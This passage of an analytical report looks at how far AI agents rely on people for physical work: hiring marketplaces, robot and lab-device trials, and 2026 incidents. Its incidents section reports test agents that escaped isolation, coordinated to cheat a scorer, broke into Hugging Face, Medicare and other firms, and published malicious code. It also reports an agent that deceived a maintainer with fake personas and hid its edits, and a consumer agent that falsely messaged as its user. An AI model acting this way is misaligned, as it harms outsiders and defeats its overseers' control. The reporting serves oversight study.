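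In a second study three months later, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, 980 from RentAHuman and one from a smaller rival, Human Pages. After removing advertisements and listings from people offering their own services, 779 real jobs were left, and requesters had already cancelled 404 of them.

Two people read each listing, and a third settled their disagreements. They found that 48.5 per cent of the jobs required some physical action, a far higher share than the 14 on-site bounties made up in February. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the February figure depends on whether a job allowed remote work, while the May coders looked for any physical action. A person who films themselves washing dishes, for example, is acting physically but can do it at home. The work has probably changed too. In *RentAHuman*,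 Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs the company, lists recordings of household chores for training robots among the jobs the site has handled.

The study is mainly about what workers have to hand over to prove that they did the job. Photographs were part of 37.1 per cent of listings, proof of identity 30.9 per cent, and video 26.6 per cent. About a quarter involved the worker's own account on another service. YeckehZaare scored each listing from 0 to 5 for how much it demanded, and 56.2 per cent scored 4 or 5. An agent that can't see the work needs evidence, which is extra work for the worker to provide, but human requesters were about as demanding. Of the listings with a human label, 55.9 per cent scored 4 or 5, compared with 58.3 per cent of those with an agent or bot label.

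In February no listing identified its poster as an agent, but by May 72 listings did. Three-quarters of those required physical action, compared with 44.7 per cent of the 676 listings whose posters were labelled human. This would make sense if agents mainly hire people for things they can't do themselves, but the evidence is weak. Requesters or the websites assign the labels, and the 72 listings came from only 20 display names. One name accounted for half of the 72 listings and also appeared on 13 listings labelled human. YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis for a later study to test.

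### Who pays, and for what

Supply far exceeds demand on the site, but the number of profiles exaggerates how many people are looking for work. In February the typical bounty had 29 applicants. In May nearly half of the listings showed none, although JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported more than 776,000 sign-ups in July. Many people seem to have signed up out of curiosity and not returned. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST article signed up mostly for that reason.

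RentAHuman seems to have earned more in its early weeks from people hoping for work than from agents. According to co-founder Alexander Liteplo's Y Combinator profile, the company reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. At the median price of $25, workers would have earned about $7,400 in total from the 295 places filled by 20 February, and RentAHuman keeps only a cut of that. About 2,000 workers paying $9.99 a month for verified profiles would bring in $20,000. This is a rough inference, because the snapshot leaves out direct bookings and deleted posts.

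Demand from agents is hard to separate from demand by the companies that use them. As JURIST points out, an agent on the site usually works for a business or developer who connected it. Y Combinator describes data collection for AI and robotics firms and an AI-managed laundromat, and the home page now offers sign campaigns and product testing. These are ordinary business purchases that a company could make without an agent. Other such marketplaces have attracted even less interest. When YeckehZaare checked again in August, Human Pages had no open listings and a third site, GoHireHumans, had four.

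Agents don't need a special website to hire people, though. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, found its painters on Yelp and its shop staff on Indeed. RentAHuman's records can't show how often this happens, and ordinary job sites have no reason to notice when a customer is a program using its owner's account.

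## Tests of AI agents operating robots and laboratory equipment

An agent that can operate a machine doesn't have to find, brief and pay a person to do the same work. How far machines can replace hired people depends on three abilities. Planning means deciding what to do and in what order. Operating a device means sending it commands its maker built in, such as telling a pipetting machine to dispense 50 microlitres. Fine movement means correcting a motion while it is under way, as a person does when a wet glass starts to slip.

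Language models are better suited to planning than to controlling fine movement, partly because they are slow. If a model takes four seconds to process a camera image and choose its next command, a ball rolling at half a metre per second will have moved two metres in that time. Conventional control programs can correct a robot's movements hundreds of times a second, so an agent usually does better to write or start one than to control the movements directly.

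### Project Fetch: programming a robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic's Project Fetch randomly assigned employees, none of them robotics experts, to a team that could use Claude or a team that had only the internet. Each team had to get a shop-bought robot dog to fetch a beach ball. They drove the dog with the manufacturer's controller, connected a computer to its camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and wrote their own program for driving it. Then they had to track its path, write a program to detect the ball, and make the dog retrieve the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed more of these tasks and worked faster. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot.

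Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report a second phase, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a team.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 min 35 s |
| All five tasks in the comparison | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

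Opus 4.7 saved time mostly by choosing good methods. It quickly found the best way to connect to the robot dog's sensors, while the teams had struggled to decide between several, and much of its code worked the first time. It did choose an outdated method for detecting the ball, which probably explains why one run took much longer at that step.

The model's times come from three runs, and the teams' times from one attempt each. The employees were also new to the robot, while the model's training data may have included its documentation. A researcher plugged the laptop into the robot dog, typed the first instruction, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. These steps take little skill, but they required a person to be present. Ilie and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and they judged the quality of the results themselves.

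They also report that Opus 4.7 failed to fetch the ball. Its program got the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but without enough control to bring it back. Neither team had managed to program this in 2025, though people using a controller learned to nudge the ball back with practice. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely do the same with more time and supporting software, but their three runs don't show this.

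The robot dog came able to walk, so Opus 4.7 did not have to work out how to move its legs. The experiment is good evidence that a model can operate a device through software, but no evidence that a model can create the low-level movements.

### Errands with a robot vacuum cleaner

*Butter-Bench* (2025), a test by Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shop and café, requires almost no fine movement. A language model directs a robot vacuum cleaner around an office. According to Andon Labs' *LLM robots can't pass butter*, the model picks from actions such as "go forward", "rotate" and "navigate to coordinate", and can take pictures and send Slack messages. The robot's own software does the driving.

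The tasks are all steps in bringing somebody butter. The model has to find the delivered packages, work out which bag probably contains the butter, notice if the person has moved, and wait until they confirm that they have taken it. The best model tested scored 40 per cent, while people averaged 95 per cent. Models had most trouble with routes with several steps and with judging what the people around them were doing. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Gemini ER 1.5, a version Google had adapted for robots.

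These scores come from 2025 models and are best read as a baseline. They show that good planning in software may not carry over to physical tasks. Andon Labs remarks that its robot could solve mathematics problems that nobody at the company could, yet kept driving off the stairs when they asked it to clean the office. A person has to carry the robot back up after each fall because it can't climb.

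### Letting the model move the arm

By autumn 2026 several research groups were letting general-purpose models choose a robot arm's movements directly. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested six such models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household-style tasks. The model sees camera images and readings of the arm's position, requests a new position for the gripper or tells it to open or close, and then looks again. The models had no training on the tasks and no ready-made skills such as "pick up the cup".

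The study tested six models at three levels of reasoning effort, with 100 attempts for each of the 18 configurations, or 1,800 in total. A configuration with a true success rate of 50% would usually succeed in 40 to 60 of its 100 attempts, so small differences between models mean little. The study found both potential and limits, and it identifies turning reasoning into reliable physical action as the hard part.

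*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model proposes an action, and separate software checks it and converts it into robot commands. The benchmark then determines whether the task succeeded, regardless of the model's own assessment. Each task's score is the average over its substeps, so a model that grasps a cup and then drops it still gets partial credit. An average of 50 could therefore mean that the model completed half of the tasks or half of each task. The difference matters in practice because a half-completed parcel delivery is useless to the customer.

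*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) compares models on spatial questions as well as on movement. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100 per cent on ten tasks from VIMA-Bench, a simulated test of handling objects on a table, while Gemini 4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 40 per cent. Yet Astra did better than Opus 5.5 on two tests of spatial questions. It scored 90.8 per cent to Opus 5.5's 85.2 on MindCube, which asks about a scene from a few pictures of it, and 77 to 59 on MMSI-Bench. Answering questions about a scene and acting in it seem to be partly separate abilities. However, with only ten tasks, a model could pass them all and still have a true success rate of about 75 per cent.

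Most of these tests take place in simulation. A simulator resets itself after a failure, while in a real kitchen someone may have to sweep up broken glass before the next attempt. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) lists one study of Astra that covers all 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark, while the comparison of several models on physical arms covers six of them. It also lists a test of Astra with two real arms at a desk. Mobile robots get less attention than robots that handle objects because their tests take so long to build and run, as the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains.

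### How an agent reads from and writes to a device

Laboratories and factories already own machines that move precisely, so an agent that can send those machines commands can avoid much of the difficulty. The obstacle has been that each machine tends to have its own programming interface, and connecting several of them can take specialists weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. It works like this:

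1. Somebody installs or writes a driver, a piece of software that translates between a computer and the device. The driver offers simple commands. A "read" command might return the temperature, and a "write" command might set it.
2. The driver lists the device on the network in a standard format, so that an agent can find it.
3. The user adds what the code doesn't reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm, in ordinary language. An agent can interview the user to collect these notes.
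4. The driver turns the notes into a reference file that covers what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply.
5. The agent consults the file and sends commands. It can do this through the Model Context Protocol, which also connects agents to RentAHuman, or through a command line or a program.
6. The agent reads the result, changes a setting and repeats. When the work needs faster reactions than the model can manage, the agent writes a script, and the devices carry on without it.

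Suppose an agent has to warm a sample to 60 degrees on a heating block whose driver allows at most 95. The agent reads the current temperature of 22 degrees, sets the target to 60, and keeps checking until the block reaches it. If it mistakenly sets the target to 150, the driver rejects the command. This protection works even if the model's judgement is poor, as long as someone has set a sensible limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a manufacturer that restricts the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm.

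Anthropic's announcement of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) doesn't explain how a device would check who is sending commands, or whether it would log them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026). The specification wasn't public at the end of August, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, in which the IT company noze reviews the launch and the partners' own accounts. The review notes that SiLA 2, an open standard for connecting laboratory instruments, has existed since 2018. For each device, MHS adds a description that a language model can read. Zhu and Cai distinguish between giving an agent more things to act on and improving its choice of actions or the checks on them. MHS mainly does the first, though its limits contribute to the checks.

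A device also needs a way to take instructions from software. Alek Kemeny of Anthropic told Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, that not all existing equipment has one. Such equipment may still be usable. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected a plate reader, which measures how samples absorb or emit light, even though it had only an on-screen interface for people. They wrote the drivers for all their instruments and the software to coordinate them in about eight hours.

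### A laser that recovers by itself

The preview includes an example from QuEra, a company whose quantum computers use lasers to control atoms. The lasers have to stay at an exact frequency. A strong disturbance can shift a laser to a wrong frequency where it remains stable and looks normal, and the computer stops until someone corrects the laser. This takes an expert five to ten minutes, plus the drive to the laboratory if it happens at night.

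QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude developed a script to recover a laser on a test rig worth about $0.7 million. Claude proposed a method, tried it, read the instruments and revised the method, and it continued overnight. According to noze, four instances of Claude divided the work. One suggested an improvement, another wrote it into the script, a third ran the script on the laser and a fourth read the log. Engineers then caused seven kinds of disturbance a hundred times each, and the script recovered the laser 695 times out of 700. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for simple faults and about 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest.

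QuEra's own pages support the 99.3 per cent success rate but describe tests on a dedicated testbed, with a move to live machines planned next. Anthropic, by contrast, writes that the agent got control of parts of the laser system inside QuEra's quantum machines. The success rate is that of an ordinary program that Claude wrote, which runs without AI and can be inspected line by line. All five failures were caused by the same condition of the rig, and the program never reported a failure as a success.

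The laser also slipped 43 times on its own during the pilot, in a laboratory where people were walking about, and the script recovered it every time. These unplanned faults are a better test than staged ones, although 43 successes out of 43 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent. At five to ten minutes each, the recoveries saved an expert roughly four to seven hours, not counting travel. The company's engineers may well have spent longer than that supervising the project, so any net saving depends on how many machines use the script.

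The engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what would count as proof. More than once, the laser specialist stopped the agent from pursuing something that looked right but wasn't. noze reports that Claude couldn't diagnose faults in the physical hardware. Claude also often stopped to ask for approval of slightly risky actions, so some experiments sat idle all night. QuEra (2026) claims in its press release that after the pilot such work needs little or no expert guidance. That may become true of running the finished script, but producing it took a lot of expert guidance.

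Sources also disagree about how much time had gone into an earlier script. QuEra says four specialists had spent two to three weeks on it, while noze says several months and adds that it worked 58 per cent of the time. Any estimate of the labour saved depends on which is right.

Claude also adjusted the twelve settings that determine how steadily the laser holds its frequency. It tried about 12,500 combinations of settings, measuring the noise after each change, and cut the noise by a factor of five. Before, the laser dropped out 1.6 times an hour, a rate that would mean about 30 failures in 19 hours. With the new settings, it didn't drop out at all in a 19-hour test. An agent that optimises one measurement may improve the reading without improving the laser, so QuEra compared Claude's settings with a specialist's manual ones on a separate instrument that Claude couldn't influence. The two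 performed alike across most of the range, and Claude's settings removed a source of noise that the specialist's left behind.

### Bubbles, missing plates and other physical faults

The biotechnology company Genentech used the standard to automate a routine measurement of the amount of protein in a sample, using a machine that pipettes liquids, a robot arm and a plate reader. Claude had to find the best pipetting speed for water and for a protein solution, and the company's automation experts considered its answers reasonable. Claude also recovered by itself when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip.

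However, the protein solution foamed, and the bubbles disturbed the machine's measurements. Claude treated the errors as a software problem and tried again in the same well with different settings, which created more bubbles. Human experts had to step in, according to both Anthropic's announcement and the trade magazine report *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026). They told Claude to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed the advice for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson for later use.

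The problem at Genentech was partly what the agent knew and partly what it could observe. A laboratory technician would have seen the foam, but Claude received error codes and had to guess at the cause. Repeating a command with new settings is a sensible response to most software errors. Better sensors might have helped. At Tetsuwan Scientific, another partner, a camera detected bubbles in a tube held by a robot arm. The system looked for other connected devices and requested approval on Slack to move the tube to a centrifuge and spin it gently.

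Carnegie Mellon's team tested the safety limits by removing a plate, rotating one, keeping the reader busy, disconnecting a camera, making a device unreachable and switching on the emergency stop. In all six cases the system stopped before anything moved. These were faults that people had anticipated and that software can recognise. At Genentech, nobody had anticipated the foam and the software could not recognise it, so the test provides little evidence about surprises of that kind.

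The agent at Carnegie Mellon handled a scientific problem better. It was measuring how a response changes with the dose of a substance, and the first plate gave a poor result because the top dose was too high. It discarded the plate, halved the top dose and ran a new plate without asking anyone. The university's researchers found that such experiments went about three times as fast as before.

All of these agents started with a laboratory that people had already equipped. In OpenAI's *Agentic calibration of superconducting qubits*, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol ran measurements on a quantum chip and used the results to choose the next measurement, but people first had to make the chip, package it and cool it in a special refrigerator. In a laboratory that is already equipped, machines under an agent's control may replace more skilled labour than written advice did in the 2026 trial with laboratory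 novices, because the machines already have the manual precision that the novices lacked.

### Robots at work and the people behind them

Robots already do a lot of physical work, mostly without language models. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024. They mainly move, weld and assemble parts in factories, where the parts arrive in the same place every time. An AI agent with access to such a robot could change what the robot does within its reach. The agent couldn't send the robot across town to collect a parcel, and it can't hire one for an afternoon as it could a courier.

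Humanoid robots could be more flexible because they can use doors, stairs and tools designed for people, but they are still rare. Market researchers estimate that between 10,000 and 20,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, many of them for research, education and demonstrations. Shipment figures don't measure how many hours of useful work the robots do.

Some of that work involves teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. Videos of robots rarely make this obvious. When the company 1X began selling its home robot Neo in October 2025, it offered to have an employee guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried the robot before the launch saw it do nothing without a human operator. At a Tesla event in 2024, people helped control the humanoid robots that mingled with guests.

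A digital agent that uses a teleoperated robot still depends on a hired person. The operator can switch between cities without travelling, but only if a robot is already in place in each. How much labour this saves depends on how often the operator has to step in. If each robot needs help a tenth of the time, one person could in theory look after ten. But if the robots need help independently of one another, two or more will need it at once about a quarter of the time, and at least one will have to wait. The number of robots in use therefore means little without the number of operators and the share of time they spend in control, which manufacturers seldom publish.

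### Steps that still need a person

These trials suggest that an agent can replace a skilled operator when the equipment is in place, takes commands from software and sends back data on what is happening. Otherwise, people still do the work. The table lists the evidence that would show a machine had taken over each step.

| Physical step | Why a person still does it | What would count as removal |
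|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Somebody plugs in cables, positions instruments and sets the safety limits | An agent gets unfamiliar equipment working in a building its developers didn't prepare, and nobody there touches anything |
| Supplies | Somebody brings new plates, chemicals and parts and removes the waste | Machines restock and clear up through months of normal use |
| Diagnosis and repair | Models misread faults that sensors don't report, and few machines can replace a broken part | An agent identifies physical faults that nobody warned it about, and a machine fixes them |
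| Work in homes, streets and shops | Objects and people move, and each place is different | Robots complete ordinary errands in hundreds of places they haven't seen, with no remote operator |

A single successful demonstration wouldn't be enough for any of these tests. The useful measure is minutes of human work per completed job, including the time of technicians, remote operators and anyone who has to free a stuck robot. It should include time spent on failed attempts, and someone other than the agent or its developer should check the results. If the figure fell from an hour to five minutes, people would still be necessary, but one person could support twelve times as many jobs. At zero, the agent would no longer need anyone on site. Robots that maintain data centres would have to reach zero before AI systems could keep their own hardware running without people.

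## Incidents in which agents affected the real world from inside a computer

An agent needs robots or hired people only for the physical steps of a task. It can break into a company's computers, copy its files or deceive its staff without them. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents they were running had done such things to outsiders or tried to. Most of these agents were taking hacking tests with their usual safeguards switched off, so the incidents are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they do it.

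### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could cheat. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, the check they were trying to fool didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so they gained nothing.

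The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data and credentials. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. The company still had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and advise its users to replace theirs.

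According to Dubach's blog summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents' first recovered action dates from 9 July, they entered the company's live systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The daily totals add up to 17,613 actions. A person performing one action a minute for eight hours a day would need 37 days to do as much. The 700 agents averaged only about 25 actions each, so the pace probably came more from the number of agents than from the speed of any one of them.

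Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its security alerts. A combination of several signals revealed the attack. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours, a job that it says would usually take days. The safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

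OpenAI was slower, although the agents were its own. The agents left their first message for one another on 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal service by overloading it, but the people who repaired it didn't know about the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company failed to act on. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin shutting down the test runs, and the next day it connected them to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that somebody had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed.

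OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning models write as they work, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since the company used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors for its review.

### Three organisations that Anthropic's models entered

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation, affecting three organisations in total. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

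Four of the runs targeted the same real company, which had the same name as the fictional target. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, an internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

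Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own once it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but warns against concluding much from three models in three different situations.

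Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package, and one way to get an account required a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for a number and failed, then found a free email service that didn't require one. Lacking money and a legal identity slowed the model down but didn't stop it, because another provider was available.

### A Medicare website in Australia

An OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicine when it broke into the statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had no instructions to hack anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Between about 4 and 5 in the morning on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to the Medicare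 website.

The agent retrieved parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information obtained included aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

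The intrusion seems to have lasted about an hour. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of its past runs, but told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email a day and a half later, on a Friday afternoon, and began to check it on Monday. They took the site offline on the evening of Tuesday 15 September, 88 days after the intrusion, and OpenAI was responsible for 83 of those days.

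The prime minister said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that at a parliamentary hearing the following month, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

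The damage was much smaller than at Hugging Face, but the case is in one way more worrying, because far more people ask agents to look up figures than to break into computers. However, this agent lacked the safeguards of the models that OpenAI sells, so one of those models might well have given up if a customer had made the same request.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, with seven models. The institute had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse to measure what the models could do at their best. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

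In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project, where anyone can propose changes and maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, then posed as several invented people to press one maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files directly to other people. One person who suspected the code was malicious opened it in a secure environment, where it could do no damage.

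AISI found no resulting harm, but the case is relevant to the arms-and-legs argument. The agent needed a human to approve the code and tried to get that approval by deception, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The attempt failed because the maintainer reviewed the code and rejected it. However, a maintainer can protect only one project, and an agent could try the same approach on many. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

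### How long the incidents went unnoticed

| Incident | Before those affected noticed | Before the developer or tester noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 2 days after the agents entered its live systems | 8 days | Hugging Face cut off access, and many runs had ended the day before |
| Anthropic's tests | Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed when Anthropic told them | About three months for the earliest | One model stopped by itself, and the software library's automatic checks removed the package |
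| Medicare | The agency learned of it from OpenAI's email, after 84 days | Up to 54 days | OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept any access |
| AISI's tests | The maintainer refused the code when asked to approve it | 3 days | AISI ended all runs within about an hour of the alert |

Accounts are available from four victims: Hugging Face, Medicare's operator and the two organisations that Anthropic reached. Only Hugging Face had noticed anything before the developer got in touch. The developers also mostly found out late, by searching old records. AISI was the fastest of the three, but nobody was watching its test as it ran, and an alert about unusual network traffic revealed the problem.

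### A stranger at the door

Agents have also moved people and goods by accident in ordinary use. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's new Muse agent sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed to a deal by itself, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived, sent a message from Robb's account falsely saying he was there. Robb learned of the visit only when Muse told him afterwards. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* adds that the price was low and that the buyer had driven 30 minutes and left angry.

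In the parcel errand, the agent depended on a person to report what had happened at the door. Muse had nobody to ask but still made a claim about the doorstep. It also didn't need to hire the buyer, who came at his own expense because he wanted a cheap keyboard. Many online buyers will travel in response to a seller's message, and an agent with a seller's account can send such messages.

The tech investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs that weren't on his shopping list. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Smith's agent first said it had no good answer, then suggested that it had misread the list. When Smith pointed out that the list didn't mention eggs, the agent conceded that it had added them for no reason. In the exchange that Smith published, the agent refers to "the cart you checked out". If that is accurate, a person approved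 the order and missed the eggs. The maintainer in AISI's test also had the final say, but examined what the agent had proposed.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence agency, cited a press report about an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. To get its user a place, it removed another customer from a waiting list and then couldn't undo the change. The harm was small, but the other customer had never agreed to deal with an agent.

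### The limits that were missing

In the large incidents, the agents were free of three limits of a single body. They could attack an outside system from the developer's computers without travelling, act in large numbers, and work quickly at any hour. The Hugging Face attack peaked over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

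The number of agents mattered most at Hugging Face, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Arguments about AI takeover had left open whether instances would act together without being told to, and here hundreds did. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched for these tests never joined in, and a few that found the others' messages declined to take part on ethical grounds. Others disrupted one another's work. But one agent that had doubts about attacking an outside company dropped them after another agent posted a "GO". In AISI's tests, too, an agent left public offers of collaboration and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them.

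Every agent depended on the computers that ran its model. AISI and OpenAI could stop the activity by ending the runs, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI quarantined the internal model that had driven the attack. At Hugging Face, activity fell after many runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why they ended then.

However, owning the computers didn't guarantee OpenAI control of them. Between 13 and 19 July, its agents also moved through the company's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Self-replication tests check whether an agent could go further and copy itself to machines elsewhere. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. People could have kept installing Mythos 5's package after the test ended if the software library hadn't removed it.

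### What is missing from the reports

Nearly all of these cases came to light because a developer or tester searched its own records and published the result. Incidents would be missing if the agent's operator kept no records or chose not to disclose them. Few other companies that run agents could afford a search like OpenAI's. The company told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, and it is spending over $500,000 a day on reviewing about 50 petabytes of data.

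Unusually, the reports from Anthropic and AISI include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Something went wrong in about one run in 23,500 at Anthropic and about one in 12 at AISI. The rates differ by a factor of about 1,900, mostly because the tests were different. AISI's agents all had internet access and were sometimes given instructions that made the exercise look impossible, while most of Anthropic's runs probably never reached the internet. Neither rate is much use for predicting how an agent that books couriers would behave. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses, though this is the company's own measurement.

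It is also hard to tell what an agent would have done in other circumstances. AISI can't be sure when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether training encouraged the behaviour and whether the agent would have gone further under other conditions, work that could take weeks or months. For METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three people spent six days at OpenAI and had AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", read most of the records.

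The small cases have the opposite bias. They come from everyday use, but people post about them because they are funny or alarming, so routine successes, such as an agent selling a keyboard without trouble, go mostly unreported. Robb described himself as a guinea pig, and Smith's story rests on a screenshot.

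## What an agent needs to keep running

While OpenAI's agents were running programs on Hugging Face's servers, the model directing them stayed on OpenAI's own computers. Every digital agent depends on the computers that run its model and on the people who house, power, repair and pay for them. An agent could run for years without some of these people before their absence made much difference, but others could stop it within seconds by withdrawing their services.

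### The chain below a running agent

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in an ordinary file. To run the model, a server loads this file into the memory of its chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). The harness that carries out the model's tool requests may run on the same server or on a laptop in another country. If the two run on separate machines, the agent stops when either machine does.

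| Link | Who provides it today | How soon an agent stops without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or anyone with a copy if the developer has published them | At the next restart, since a copy already in memory keeps running |
| Chips | A cloud company or the developer | At once, unless other chips can take over |
| Electricity | Power stations and grid operators | After minutes on batteries, or perhaps a day or two on diesel generators if the site has them |
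| Cooling | Engineers on site | Within minutes, as chips shut down to avoid damage |
| Network | Telecoms companies | Within seconds, for anything outside the building |
| Repairs | Technicians and contractors | After months or years, as faults build up |
| Spare parts | Chip factories and their suppliers | After years |
| Payment | The user, or the company that runs the agent | Within seconds on prepaid credit, or weeks on a monthly bill |

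The times are for a single site, and they are rough because sites keep different amounts of fuel and spare parts. An operator with a second provider ready can move an agent when the first one fails, since the agent's notes and conversation are small enough to send in moments.

An agent with no owner would have trouble covering its costs. Given its success rate on the Remote Labor Index and the median project price there, the best agent would earn an average of about $32 per attempt, while the testers let it spend up to $150 for each one. Most attempts may cost much less than that, and an agent could choose only the kinds of work it does well. Still, an agent that has to earn the money for its own computing is in a much weaker position than one backed by a company.

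Companies have little reason to test how long a large data centre would run unattended, so estimates for the parts that fail slowly rest on assumptions. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about six and a half years. But AI servers often hold eight chips each, and if one dead chip disables the whole server, half of the servers would be out of action after about ten months. Software that works around dead chips would bring the figure back towards six years. A broken pump could stop the servers within an afternoon, because one pump may cool hundreds of them and somebody has to fix it. The power supply might fail first, since power stations need staff and many need regular deliveries of fuel.

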